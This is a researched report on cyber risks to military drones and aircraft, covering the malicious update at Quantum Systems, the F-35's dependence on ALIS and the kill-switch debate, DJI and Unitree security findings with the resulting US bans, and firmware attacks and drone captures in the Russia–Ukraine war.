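A radio attacker has to be within range of each drone, and steering one with false satellite signals takes continuous attention. An update copies itself to every customer, including drones in a hangar or on another continent. Control stations multiply the effect. Suppose a maker has supplied 3,000 stations, each for 20 drones, the ratio in the Pentagon's request for cheap attack drones. If 2 percent of the stations install a malicious update before the maker withdraws it, the number of drones at risk is

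3,000 × 0.02 × 20 = 1,200

The malware can also wait and act everywhere on the same day, which no single transmitter could do.

An attacker using this route must prepare the malware in advance and make it work on whatever versions and hardware the customers have. The malware also leaves a copy on every machine it reaches, so one alert customer can find it and warn all the others.

### The attack on Quantum Systems

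Quantum Systems, a drone maker based near Munich, supplies reconnaissance drones to Ukraine and to the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. Its Vector drone is known in Germany as the Falke (falcon). Operators use the company's QBase software to plan missions, control flights and process the information the drones collect.

In late October 2026, Quantum Systems discovered intruders in its corporate network. They had reached the server that distributes QBase updates and put an infected file there, according to reports by Der Spiegel and the Financial Times, summarised by the Russian security news site SecurityLab in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026). Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that the file was disguised as an official update and had spread to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers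 before a check found it. SecurityLab adds that the update had raised suspicion because it arrived in an irregular way.

The Bundeswehr stopped using all of Quantum Systems' drones, according to Euronews' *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the restrictions kept the manufacturer out of recent military exercises. On 13 November the company told Reuters that the German drones were flying again, and 24 Orë's *Quantum Systems* (2026) reports its assurance that the fleet was operating normally worldwide.

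In a statement the day before, the company had blamed "hostile actors" and said it had contained the threat with the authorities' help. It said the drones posed no risk to users, according to a dpa report carried by InternetUA in *Виробник дронів для України Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки* (2026). The German defence ministry declined to comment. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports the "no risk" assurance. The company has an obvious interest in giving this assurance, which doesn't explain what the malware could have done before anyone noticed.

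No public report confirms that the malware infected an aircraft. Geekweek Interia's *Cyberatak na producenta dronów. Używają je Niemcy i Ukraina* (2026) says the attackers aimed to spread it to customers' servers and not directly to the drones. Drones could still be at risk, because a control station can give a drone orders without infecting it. It isn't publicly known how many customers installed the file, what it was designed to do, or whether the intruders kept access to any customer's network. SecurityLab noted in mid-November that nobody had published technical details that would help other users search for the malware.

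Perhaps the most important unknown is whether the fake update had a valid signature. Without one, a station that checks signatures properly would have refused to install it. A valid signature would mean the intruders had got further into the company than its distribution server.

The effect on Ukraine is also unclear. Ukrainian forces use the company's drones, but the reports don't name the "other customers" that received the file. SecurityLab found no reports of infected ground stations in other countries and says the Bundeswehr was the only customer to suspend flights. Ukraine's stations may have been clean, or its forces may have decided they couldn't do without the drones.

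Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. The public prosecutor's office in Bamberg is investigating, according to dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026), and German media report that military counterintelligence, the domestic intelligence service and the federal cybersecurity agency are also involved. Russia has the clearest motive, though motive alone is weak evidence. The company planned to supply Ukraine with tens of thousands of interceptor drones, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026), and it says that firms supporting Ukraine are targets because of that work. 24 Kanal also describes a group, GhostShell, that has posed as an interceptor maker since February 2026 to get into Ukrainian defence networks, but doesn't connect it with this attack.

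The only confirmed operational effect was that the Bundeswehr grounded its own drones, which counts as "block" on the scale of compromise. Grounding them was sensible because malware in QBase could in principle have leaked missions or sent false orders. But this response also means that an attacker may be able to ground a fleet with malware that does almost nothing, if someone discovers it.

### Other defences and their limits

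Makers can limit the damage from a stolen key by using separate signing keys for aircraft firmware, station software and mission data. They can also keep a master key offline and use it only to replace the others. Some require two people to approve each release from different machines. This protects against one dishonest or hacked employee, but both people may approve the same tampered file if neither can check its contents.

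Reproducible builds can reveal whether an update was tampered with while it was being built. The maker sets up its build tools so that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. A second team then builds the update on a separate server and compares the two files' cryptographic fingerprints. This would probably have exposed the SolarWinds malware, because a clean server would have produced a different file. The comparison doesn't expose malicious code already in the source, because both servers would build it into the update. Customers can repeat the build only if the maker gives them the source code.

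In a staged release, a few customers or stations get the update first. If malware has a probability p of revealing itself on any one station during the trial, the chance that at least one of n stations reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5 percent and 20 stations, the chance of detection is about 64 percent. If the malware waits until after the trial, p is zero and adding stations doesn't help. Staged release works better against accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The file contained data for detecting threats, and the company had been releasing such data without the stages it used for its main program. Armed forces could easily make the same mistake with mission data, which they often need in a hurry.

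To verify an update offline, a unit copies it to an isolated computer and checks the signature with a public key obtained earlier by another route. It can also compare the file's fingerprint with one that the maker sends separately. A fingerprint posted on the same server as the file is useless if that server is hacked, because the attacker can replace both. An isolated computer may also keep accepting updates signed with a stolen key because it has not received the maker's cancellation of that key.

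The table shows which defences would stop a malicious update, depending on what the intruder controls.

| Intruder controls | Code signing | Reproducible builds | Staged release | Offline verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | No | No | If the malware shows itself early | No |
| Build server | No | Yes | If the malware shows itself early | Only against a separately built copy |
| Stolen signing key | No | If customers compare fingerprints | If the intruder can't bypass the stages | If the true fingerprint arrives separately |
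| Distribution server | Yes | If customers compare fingerprints | If the intruder can't bypass the stages | Yes |

### The F-35's dependence on outside data

The F-35 is a crewed fighter, but public audits describe its dependence on outside data in far more detail than is available for any military drone. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, built the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to track parts, plan maintenance and support mission planning. Mechanics plug portable computers into the aircraft and exchange data with ALIS.

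GAO found in *F-35 Sustainment* (2016) that data from the whole American fleet passed through one central entry point and one main operating unit. Neither had a backup, so a failure of either could take the entire fleet offline. Programme officials have said that units can fly for about 30 days without a connection, so a failure wouldn't ground every aircraft immediately.

In *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), GAO reported that even without an attack, electronic records for parts were often missing or wrong, so ALIS could indicate that an aircraft shouldn't fly when it was ready. Some squadron leaders flew anyway, and people who get used to ignoring false warnings may also ignore a real one. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra work because ALIS didn't function as needed. An intruder who altered the parts records could keep aircraft on the ground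 without touching their flight software.

DOT&E reported that cyber tests in 2018 found weaknesses in ALIS that earlier tests had already identified. In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), and planned to finish the change by the end of 2022, but it missed that date. The first ODIN servers were smaller and lighter but ran the existing ALIS software, so they didn't remove its flaws.

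The F-35 also depends on mission data files, which describe the radars and other equipment it may meet in a particular region so that its sensors can recognise them. Specialists at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare the files, some of them in laboratories that serve partner countries. A false entry could make a dangerous radar look harmless, which would count as "mislead" on the scale of compromise. An old file can have the same effect if the enemy has changed its equipment, so an attacker or an unwilling supplier might only need to delay an update.

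### Could the United States disable exported F-35s?

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Some Europeans asked whether the Americans could also disable the F-35s they had sold to Europe. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that a "kill switch" was "more than just a rumour". He gave no proof, and said it would be much easier to ground the aircraft through the mission-planning system.

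The Pentagon's F-35 office replied, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin said it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the aircraft. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft", and the Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its jets from outside. Belgium and Switzerland had bought or ordered the aircraft and had reason to defend the choice, but they also knew more about their contracts than most critics did.

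Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, answered that he couldn't know whether a kill switch existed and couldn't take the American government's word for it. He regretted his part in Denmark's purchase, because the United States could disable the aircraft simply by withholding spare parts. The War Zone made a similar argument in *You Don't Need A 'Kill Switch' To Hobble Exported F-35s* (2025).

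Jarlov's argument is stronger than the claim about a hidden kill switch, because it doesn't depend on secret technology. Nobody has published evidence of such a switch. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) found that only about 55 percent of the American fleet could perform its missions in March 2023, partly because of parts shortages and repair delays. If the United States has trouble keeping its own aircraft ready, a customer without American support would probably do worse. However, a cut-off would take effect over weeks or months, rather than at once as a kill switch would.

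A supplier that controls an aircraft's software and signing keys could in principle send an update that disables it, even if the aircraft was built without a way to do this. Code signing would offer no protection because the signature would be genuine. The customer could refuse to install the update, but would then go without the supplier's fixes too. Israel has reduced this dependence by negotiating the right to add its own systems to its F-35s.

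Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested in February 2026 that owners could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, which would mean bypassing the maker's restrictions and running other software. He didn't explain how. An air force that managed it would still have to find spare parts and write its own updates and mission data.

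## Foreign components, backdoors and the American bans on DJI drones

Many American drone users depend on China's DJI, the world's largest drone maker. Since 2017 the U.S. government has gradually shut the company out of the armed forces, then other federal agencies, and now the U.S. market for new models. When officials call the drones a security risk, they may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

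| Worry | What would show it | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The drone or its app sends data to the maker | Recordings of the network traffic | Watch |
| A careless flaw lets outsiders in | A researcher exploits a mistake in the code | Up to command, for anyone who finds it |
| The maker built a deliberate backdoor | Hidden access, plus evidence that someone meant to put it there | Up to command, for whoever knows about it |
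| The supplier withholds parts or updates | Contracts, market shares and past cut-offs | Block |

A backdoor differs from a flaw mainly in intent, which is rarely clear from the code. A programmer who wanted deniable access would make the backdoor look like a mistake. A test that finds nothing also goes out of date quickly, because it covers one version with one set of settings and the maker can release another version the next week. Laboratory tests also can't show whether a supplier will stop deliveries.

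### What tests of DJI's products have found

The audits of data transmission are mostly favourable to DJI. In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested three DJI models for an American drone company and found some security weaknesses, but no evidence that the drones sent data to DJI, China or any other unexpected recipient. A Pentagon report that leaked in 2021 cleared two models built for government customers, finding "no malicious code or intent". The Pentagon responded that nobody had authorised the report's release and that it still considered DJI's products a potential threat. Most of these drones were special government versions, so the results are a poor guide to the drones ordinary customers buy. DJI has since released another independent assessment, according to McNabb (2026).

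In July 2020 two security companies, Synacktiv in France and GRIMM in the United States, reported that the Android version of DJI's GO 4 app collected identifying details about the user's phone and could install software from DJI's servers, bypassing the checks in Google's app store. DJI replied that the updater was meant to replace hacked copies of the app that evaded DJI's flight limits. This is plausible, but whoever controlled those servers could have used the same function to put spyware on a chosen customer's phone. Neither security company reported catching DJI doing this.

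Researchers have also found many careless flaws. In 2017 the security researcher Kevin Finisterre discovered that DJI staff had left secret keys in public code. The keys gave access to customers' flight logs and identity documents. In 2023 a team led from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany described 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones. Some let an attacker run their own code on the drone, and some could crash it in flight. DJI fixed them before the team published. Other cheap drones have similar problems. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) cites earlier work that found unencrypted command channels and exposed video streams in Holy Stone drones.

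Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a DJI drone. The U.S. government may have classified evidence of one, but it has released none in nine years and several court cases. The public evidence gives much stronger grounds for distrusting DJI's security practices than for accusing the company of sabotage.

DJI can also ground its drones across a whole region without a backdoor, by openly changing their software in a routine update. In 2017, when Islamic State was using DJI quadcopters as bombers, the company added large parts of Iraq and Syria to the software's no-fly zones, though users found ways around the limits.

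### DroneID and the dispute over AeroScope

DJI's DroneID signal contains the drone's serial number, speed and position, as well as the operator's position. DJI designed it so that police and airports could find reckless pilots, and in 2017 it began selling them a receiver, AeroScope, that could pick up the signal from many kilometres away. In a war, the signal only lets the enemy "watch", but they can use the operator's position to aim artillery and kill the operator.

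In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, wrote to DJI that Russian forces were using AeroScope to direct missiles, and asked the company to block its products in Russia. Some Ukrainians also accused DJI of disabling Ukraine's own AeroScope receivers while Russia's kept working. DJI denied this and suggested that power and internet failures were the cause. It said it couldn't switch off DroneID on drones already sold, but offered to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine, which would have stopped Ukrainian pilots too. In April it suspended sales in both countries. Neither side published receiver records that would show whether DJI had interfered.

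Russia may not have needed AeroScope to locate Ukrainian pilots. That April, DJI told The Verge that DroneID was encrypted, which implied that only DJI's own receivers could read it. Finisterre then showed readable DroneID data from a small DJI drone, and *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) confirmed the finding for both of the radio systems it examined. Decoding the signal requires knowledge of its format but no secret key, so anyone with suitable equipment and skill could have done it without DJI's help.

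American rules now require most civilian drones to transmit their own position and their operator's without encryption, so the open DroneID broadcast isn't by itself evidence of malice. Soldiers in Ukraine responded to the broadcast by loading altered firmware that suppresses it.

### The remote-access service in Unitree's robot dogs

The evidence against Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, comes much closer to showing a backdoor. In 2025 Finisterre and Andreas Makris reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained a remote-access service that customers hadn't been told about. It started automatically when the robot was online. Anyone with the right key could find connected robots, look through their cameras and control them. The researchers counted almost 2,000 robots that had used the service. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) calls this a "backdoor-like state"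 that allowed surveillance without authentication.

Unitree said hackers had obtained the management key for a third-party service, and it shut the service down. Unitree didn't explain why customers didn't know about the service. The hidden access doesn't prove that Unitree meant to spy, because engineers often install remote access for repairs and forget to remove it. The armed forces had some reason to care, because in 2023 U.S. Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be a Go1.

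Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that the two-legged G1, a newer Unitree robot, sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) traces the servers to China and describes an update service on the robot that also receives commands. A careless flaw in the G1's Bluetooth set-up also let a nearby attacker take full control, and every unit shared the same built-in keys. Even so, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called its security design "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics".

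### From an Army order to a nationwide restriction

On 2 August 2017 the U.S. Army told its units to stop using DJI products, uninstall the company's apps and remove batteries and storage cards. It cited cyber vulnerabilities described in a classified Army study. In May 2018 the Pentagon suspended the purchase and use of all commercial off-the-shelf drones until it had a plan to address such risks.

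Congress then passed a narrower ban. Section 848 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 bars the Pentagon from buying or flying drones that are made in China or contain certain Chinese parts, such as flight controllers, radios, cameras and ground control systems. The act for fiscal 2023 added Russia, Iran and North Korea to the ban. The American Security Drone Act, passed in December 2023, extended similar restrictions to the rest of the federal government, with exceptions for some security and research work. Since December 2025, the law has also barred most agencies from flying such drones and restricted the use of federal grants to buy them, which affects many police and fire departments.

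| Start | Measure | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Army order | Army use of DJI products | Overtaken by later law |
| May 2018 | Pentagon halt | Military use of off-the-shelf drones | Overtaken by later law |
| December 2019 | Fiscal 2020 defence act, section 848 | Military purchase and use of Chinese drones and key parts | In force, since widened |
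| October 2022 | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Pentagon contracts with DJI | In force, partly back before a court |
| December 2023 | American Security Drone Act | Federal purchase, use and funding | In force, due to expire in December 2028 |
| December 2025 | FCC's Covered List | Approval of new foreign models | In force with exemptions, under challenge |
| July 2026 | Two FCC proposals | Sale of some models already approved | No final decision announced |

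The restriction that matters most to private buyers comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't get that approval. A December 2024 law gave security agencies a year to assess DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel, and would have put both on the list automatically if no agency finished in time. DJI wrote to five agencies in March, June and December 2025 asking them to examine its products, but none began a review, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026).

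On 21 December 2025, two days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House declared that all foreign-made drones and critical components posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC listed them the next day, and its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) gives the agencies' reasons. The agencies argued that foreign governments could make companies hand over data or change a drone's behaviour, and that drones could be "disabled at will via software updates". They also feared that a supplier might withhold updates or quietly degrade its products.

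These arguments concern what a supplier could do, and the agencies did not report finding a backdoor in a DJI drone. They also wrote that the United States had to stop importing new foreign models to build up its own industry. This second reason helps explain why the listing covers drones from allies such as France and Japan, since fear of Chinese law can't be the reason there.

The listing stops new models, but the FCC (2025) told consumers that they could keep using drones they already owned and that shops could still sell models it had approved earlier. It later revoked some approvals that DJI and Autel had received shortly before the listing, without publishing which ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update*. The ban exempts software updates for approved drones at least until the end of 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Bans Import of Foreign Drones and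 Critical Components*. If that exemption lapses, the American rule could leave owners without security fixes, which is one of the harms the agencies feared from China.

### The FCC proposals of July 2026

In July 2026 the commission proposed to stop imports and sales of some models it had already approved. One proposal, set out in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), targets nine companies. The commission suspects eight of them of selling copies of banned equipment under other names, and none of those eight answered its questions as required.

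The ninth, the Chinese farm-drone maker XAG, asked for another 60 days to answer two questions because it first had to find out whether Chinese export controls allowed it to answer them. The request is concrete support for the agencies' concern that Chinese law can limit what a manufacturer tells an American regulator, though it is not evidence about whether XAG's drones are safe.

The other proposal covers "military-grade" foreign drones. The FCC (2026) would apply that label to any drone with at least one of seven features:

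- a takeoff weight of 55 pounds or more
- equipment for spraying pesticides and similar substances
- a thermal camera
- LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser
- a docking station for landing and recharging
- a design specially meant to carry military equipment
- the ability to fly in a swarm, including for light shows

This proposal would still allow sales to the federal government and let owners keep flying drones they had already bought. On 1 December 2026, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described the rules as proposed.

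### DJI in court

In February 2026, DJI asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to overturn its placement on the Federal Communications Commission's Covered List. In the petition, DJI (2026) argued that the commission had exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects people and companies from losing property without due process. The case still appears to be pending.

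The other case concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. DJI says that the Chinese military neither owns nor controls it. A district judge upheld the listing in 2025, but on 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit appeals court sent part of the case back to him in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the court rejected DJI's complaints about due process and unequal treatment. The court also rejected the claim that the public record contained no evidence of the relevant government assistance.

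DJI won on the question of whether it contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but officials had blacked out everything under the heading in the public version, DroneDJ reports. The judge may now read the classified version and decide whether it supports the listing. DJI remains on the list in the meantime, and the Pentagon gave additional reasons for including it when it published a new list in June 2026, according to DroneLife.

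Neither case is likely to settle whether the drones are secure, because a company's ties to an army don't determine whether its products are dangerous.

### What American users object to

Most respondents to the "military-grade" proposal opposed it. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports that the critics included sheriffs and farmers, and that even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, wouldn't fully endorse the plan. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, but Skydio's reluctance is telling because it stands to gain customers from a ban.

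Timm, who began flying drones professionally almost ten years ago, compares the seven features to laws that define an "assault weapon" by parts that look frightening. He points out that thermal cameras are among the most useful tools for search and rescue, firefighting and building inspection. DJI called the plan to withdraw approved models a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*.

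The users' best argument is that the features have little to do with the four worries. A thermal camera makes a drone more useful to an attacker who has bought it, but doesn't make it more likely to contain a backdoor. The features do matter somewhat for data leaks, which are more serious when the camera records more. Inspecting each model's software would address the risk more directly, but it would take longer and need repeating after every update.

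### How Blue UAS vets drones

The Pentagon keeps a list, called Blue UAS, of small drones that its units can buy without a special exemption. It began in 2020 with five models. Assessors trace the parts named in section 848 to check that none come from a banned country, and they test each drone's hardware and software for weaknesses. The Defense Contract Management Agency now runs the list. A related list covers approved components.

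This vetting addresses data leaks and careless flaws better than a ban by country does, because assessors examine the product itself. But they approve a particular configuration, which an update can change, and they may miss a well-hidden backdoor. Western suppliers can make careless mistakes too, and PX4, which some American makers use, leaves authentication off by default.

The FCC's ban exempts Blue UAS drones and drones assembled in the United States with at least 65 percent American components by value. In July, the FCC (2026) extended both exemptions by a year, to 1 January 2028. It also removed the expiry date for foreign products that the Pentagon had approved individually after their makers promised to move production to the United States.

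### Chinese parts in American drones

These extensions suggest that American makers still need foreign parts. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for how much of a typical American drone comes from China, partly because manufacturers treat their parts lists as trade secrets. The dependence is clearest in motors and batteries. China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which small electric motors use, and most of the world's lithium-ion cells. Section 848 doesn't list motors or batteries, so a drone can meet the military's rules with Chinese ones, but the FCC counts both as critical components.

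Radios and chips are harder to judge. American drone makers can buy advanced processors designed by American companies and often made in Taiwan, but many inexpensive radio modules and circuit boards for FPV drones come from China. On a drone with $1,000 worth of parts, the 65 percent rule allows $350 of foreign content. A $5 radio chip uses little of that allowance, yet it could handle every command the drone receives. A plain motor costs more and contains no software to tamper with. The rule therefore limits economic dependence but is a poor test for backdoors.

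China has already used this dependence to disrupt deliveries of American drones without hacking them. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service, and cut the company off from its battery supplier. Skydio's drones were on the Pentagon's approved list, but the company had to ration batteries to one per drone and expected to wait until the following spring for new suppliers.

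## Compromised drone firmware and software in the Russia–Ukraine war

Although DJI suspended sales, the Russian and Ukrainian armies still get its drones through third parties. The Mavic 3, a quadcopter that both armies use widely, comes with civilian software that enforces no-fly zones, limits height and distance, and broadcasts the operator's position. Technicians on both sides therefore rewrite the firmware before soldiers fly the drone near the enemy.

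Rewriting the firmware also creates a new point of attack. Soldiers have to trust whoever wrote the altered version and whoever runs the server it comes from, and these are often volunteers with far less money for security than DJI.

### The Russian "1001" firmware

The best-documented case involves "1001", a Russian firmware for DJI drones. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* traces it to a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front, which released the first version in summer 2023. The firmware switches off the DroneID signal, so AeroScope and similar receivers no longer detect the drone. It removes no-fly zones and limits on height and distance. It also lets the drone fly without GPS, which makes false satellite signals useless against it. After a technician installs the firmware, the owner can't go back to DJI's version.

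The group supplies service centres with specially prepared laptops, known as terminals, for installing the firmware on drones that people bring in. The terminals apparently get new versions from the group's remote server, so every centre depends on it. The group doesn't publish the firmware. Shakirov thinks it chose this arrangement to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, though he mentions occasional reports of leaks.

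By August 2024 the network had more than 400 centres and claimed to have converted over 90,000 drones. DroneXL (2024) reports that experts such as Samuel Bendett doubted the figure and that nobody can verify it independently. Shakirov finds it believable. The claimed total rose from 100,000 on 16 August 2024 to 200,000 on 2 March 2025, which gives

100,000 drones ÷ 198 days ≈ 505 drones per day

or one or two a day for each centre. This shows that the centres could have done the work, but not that they did.

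In early July 2025, intruders broke into the group's servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and then shut the servers down. The developers announced the attack themselves. They told the centres to disconnect their terminals and called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

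That check is only partly reassuring. The tampered SolarWinds updates went unnoticed for months, and nobody has said publicly how the intruders got into the 1001 servers or how long they had access. The false message shows that they could send at least some content to the terminals, but it isn't publicly known whether the terminals checked a signature before accepting new firmware. When Shakirov wrote, nobody had claimed responsibility, although he considered Ukrainian military intelligence a reasonable guess.

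The confirmed damage is a pause in conversions, which counts as "block" on the scale of compromise. At the claimed rate, a week's pause would delay about 3,500 drones, but The Record later described the disruption as brief, and the centres could have caught up. Drones that already had the firmware could fly without the server.

The intruders may have given up a bigger opportunity to install malicious firmware, which could have transmitted operators' positions for months. Their false message alerted the developers at once. Perhaps they couldn't alter the firmware, or preferred immediate disruption.

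Ukraine had claimed a similar attack in February 2024, against another volunteer project, COS Project, which made firmware for drone controllers and monitors. According to Kyiv Post, Ukrainian military intelligence said that the attack had disabled a "friend or foe" identification system and that Russian troops had lost access to their drones. Shakirov describes a smaller effect, saying that users couldn't update their controllers through the project's servers. He says the attackers apparently flooded the servers with traffic, which can make a server unavailable without giving anyone access to the firmware on it.

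Ukraine's military software is also a target. In 2022, Ukraine accused Russian hackers of preparing malware to steal information from users of Delta, its system for combining data from drones, satellites and other sensors. Ukrainian officials said they stopped the campaign while it was being prepared, but attacks on Delta continued, according to The Record.

### Malware in captured Ukrainian drones

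Both armies recover crashed drones to study or reuse them, so the original owner can leave something harmful inside. In April 2025, Forbes reported that Ukraine was putting malware in its drones to exploit this. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of the article, the evidence came from a video on social media and a Reddit post about it.

According to dev.ua, a Russian drone-training project made a similar claim on its Telegram channel, saying that operators had found "several worm-infected birds" at the front and that the malware came in several variants. Russians had little reason to invent a Ukrainian success, though the project may have wanted to scare soldiers out of carelessly plugging in captured drones. Nobody appears to have published a sample of the malware.

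Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* lists three alleged effects, and Euromaidan Press adds a fourth. Some of these effects are much more believable than others.

- **Blocking reprogramming** is the easiest to believe, because many of the chips in flight controllers have settings that lock their memory.
- **Burning out a USB port** would probably take a circuit that sends too much voltage into the computer. That is sabotaged hardware, and software alone would rarely manage it.
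- **Revealing the new operator's position** would require the drone to send its location over a radio link that Ukrainian forces can receive.
- **Hijacking the drone after the Russians relaunch it** would require a backdoor in the firmware and a Ukrainian transmitter within range at the right moment.

The last effect would count as "command", but no account describes a particular flight in which it happened. The video supports the claim that some captured drones contained something harmful. It doesn't show how many did or whether any Russian operator died as a result.

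Even a false rumour of malware could help Ukraine, because Russian technicians would have to inspect every captured drone before connecting it to a computer. Such an attack is possible in principle, as Aleks showed in 2026 with flaws that let an infected drone attack its control station. A unit can limit the damage by connecting captured drones only to an isolated, expendable laptop.

### The attack on Gaskar

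In July 2025 Ukrainian hackers attacked Gaskar, a Russian company that supplies drones to the military. The two sides describe very different results.

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that the attackers copied the company's employee records and drone designs for Ukraine's forces. It says they then deleted everything on the company's servers, including 10 terabytes of backups, and stopped its internet, accounting and production systems. The electronic door locks also failed, so staff had to leave through the fire exits. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, a hacker group, said that "thousands of drones" would be slow to reach the front, according to The Record.

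Gaskar told a Russian news channel that there had been "an attempted attack" but that the company was working normally and its facilities had not stopped. The Record could not verify the hackers' claims.

Both sides had reason to exaggerate. A company that has lost its design files might still assemble drones from parts in stock, so the statement that "facilities have not stopped" doesn't rule out serious damage to its computers. Wiped servers don't prove that thousands of drones failed to arrive, and neither side has published delivery records that would show whether they did.

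If the Ukrainian account is right, the attack counts as both "watch", because files were stolen, and "block", because production was lost. The stolen designs could help Ukraine look for weaknesses in the drones' radios or navigation. Neither side reported that the attackers changed the firmware Gaskar installs, so there is no sign that its finished drones became unsafe for Russia to use.

### Claims that drones were taken over in flight

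Both sides regularly claim to have "seized" or "landed" an enemy drone by electronic means. To show a hijacking, they would need evidence that the drone followed their commands, such as a recording of those commands or a flight through several points they had chosen beforehand. A soft landing is not enough, because a drone may land by itself after losing its link.

Ukrinform's *SOF unit seizes Russian recon drone in Chernihiv region* says that Ukrainian special forces "managed to intercept control" of a Takhion, a small Russian reconnaissance aircraft, and land it safely. The unit's own statement says only that operators "used an electronic warfare system to land" the drone in good condition. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian special operations fighters land Russian reconnaissance drone in Sumy region* quotes almost the same statement but gives a different region, so it may describe the same event.

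Neither report identifies the link involved. The operators may have sent false commands, jammed the aircraft until it began an automatic landing, or given it a false position. The capture is fairly well supported because the Ukrainians had the drone, but the claim that they controlled it in flight rests on a reporter's paraphrase.

Other claims describe a lower level of compromise than their headlines suggest. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) says in its subheading that spoofing was tricking some Shaheds into landing. That belongs at the "mislead" level, and a basic Shahed has no command link to take over. Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or "suppressed" 417 of the 466 Shaheds and decoys launched in one attack that December, but the figure doesn't show how many were brought down by false signals.

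In July 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti announced that a soldier had "infiltrated the system" of a Ukrainian drone. The war correspondent it quoted said only that the soldier had become an "invisible virtual passenger" who could see through the drone's camera, which is ordinary video interception.

ArmyInform's *Neutralized in midair* (2026) describes a Ukrainian unit "landing" Russian Sudoplatov FPV drones. The drones lost their connection, so the unit had jammed them. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Disables Russian Molniya Strike UAV with Electronic Warfare* describes how a Molniya-2, a cheap Russian strike drone, lost control and crashed as a Ukrainian FPV drone approached, possibly because the Ukrainian drone carried a jammer.

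Jamming can let troops capture an enemy drone. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian soldiers neutralize Russian Molniya-2 drone using electronic warfare systems* reports that Ukrainian troops jammed a Molniya-2, disarmed it on the ground and took it away for study. Some captures involve no electronic attack. RT's *Боец бригады «Волки» Тихий захватил тяжёлый дрон Vampire ВСУ* (2026) reports that a Russian soldier captured a Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian bomber drone, after it made a forced landing with a flat battery. UNITED24 Media says that Russian workshops have modified captured heavy drones for reuse, but that the practice never became widespread.

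None of these cases shows "command". Hijacking is still possible on drones with unauthenticated links, and a unit that had found a reliable method would have good reason to keep it secret. But jamming is easier and stops an attack just as well, which is probably why it accounts for so many of the documented cases.

### How SpaceX cut off Russian drones

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives a drone a command link that works far beyond the horizon and is hard to jam from the ground. It has never officially been on sale in Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals imported through other countries and registered to front men.

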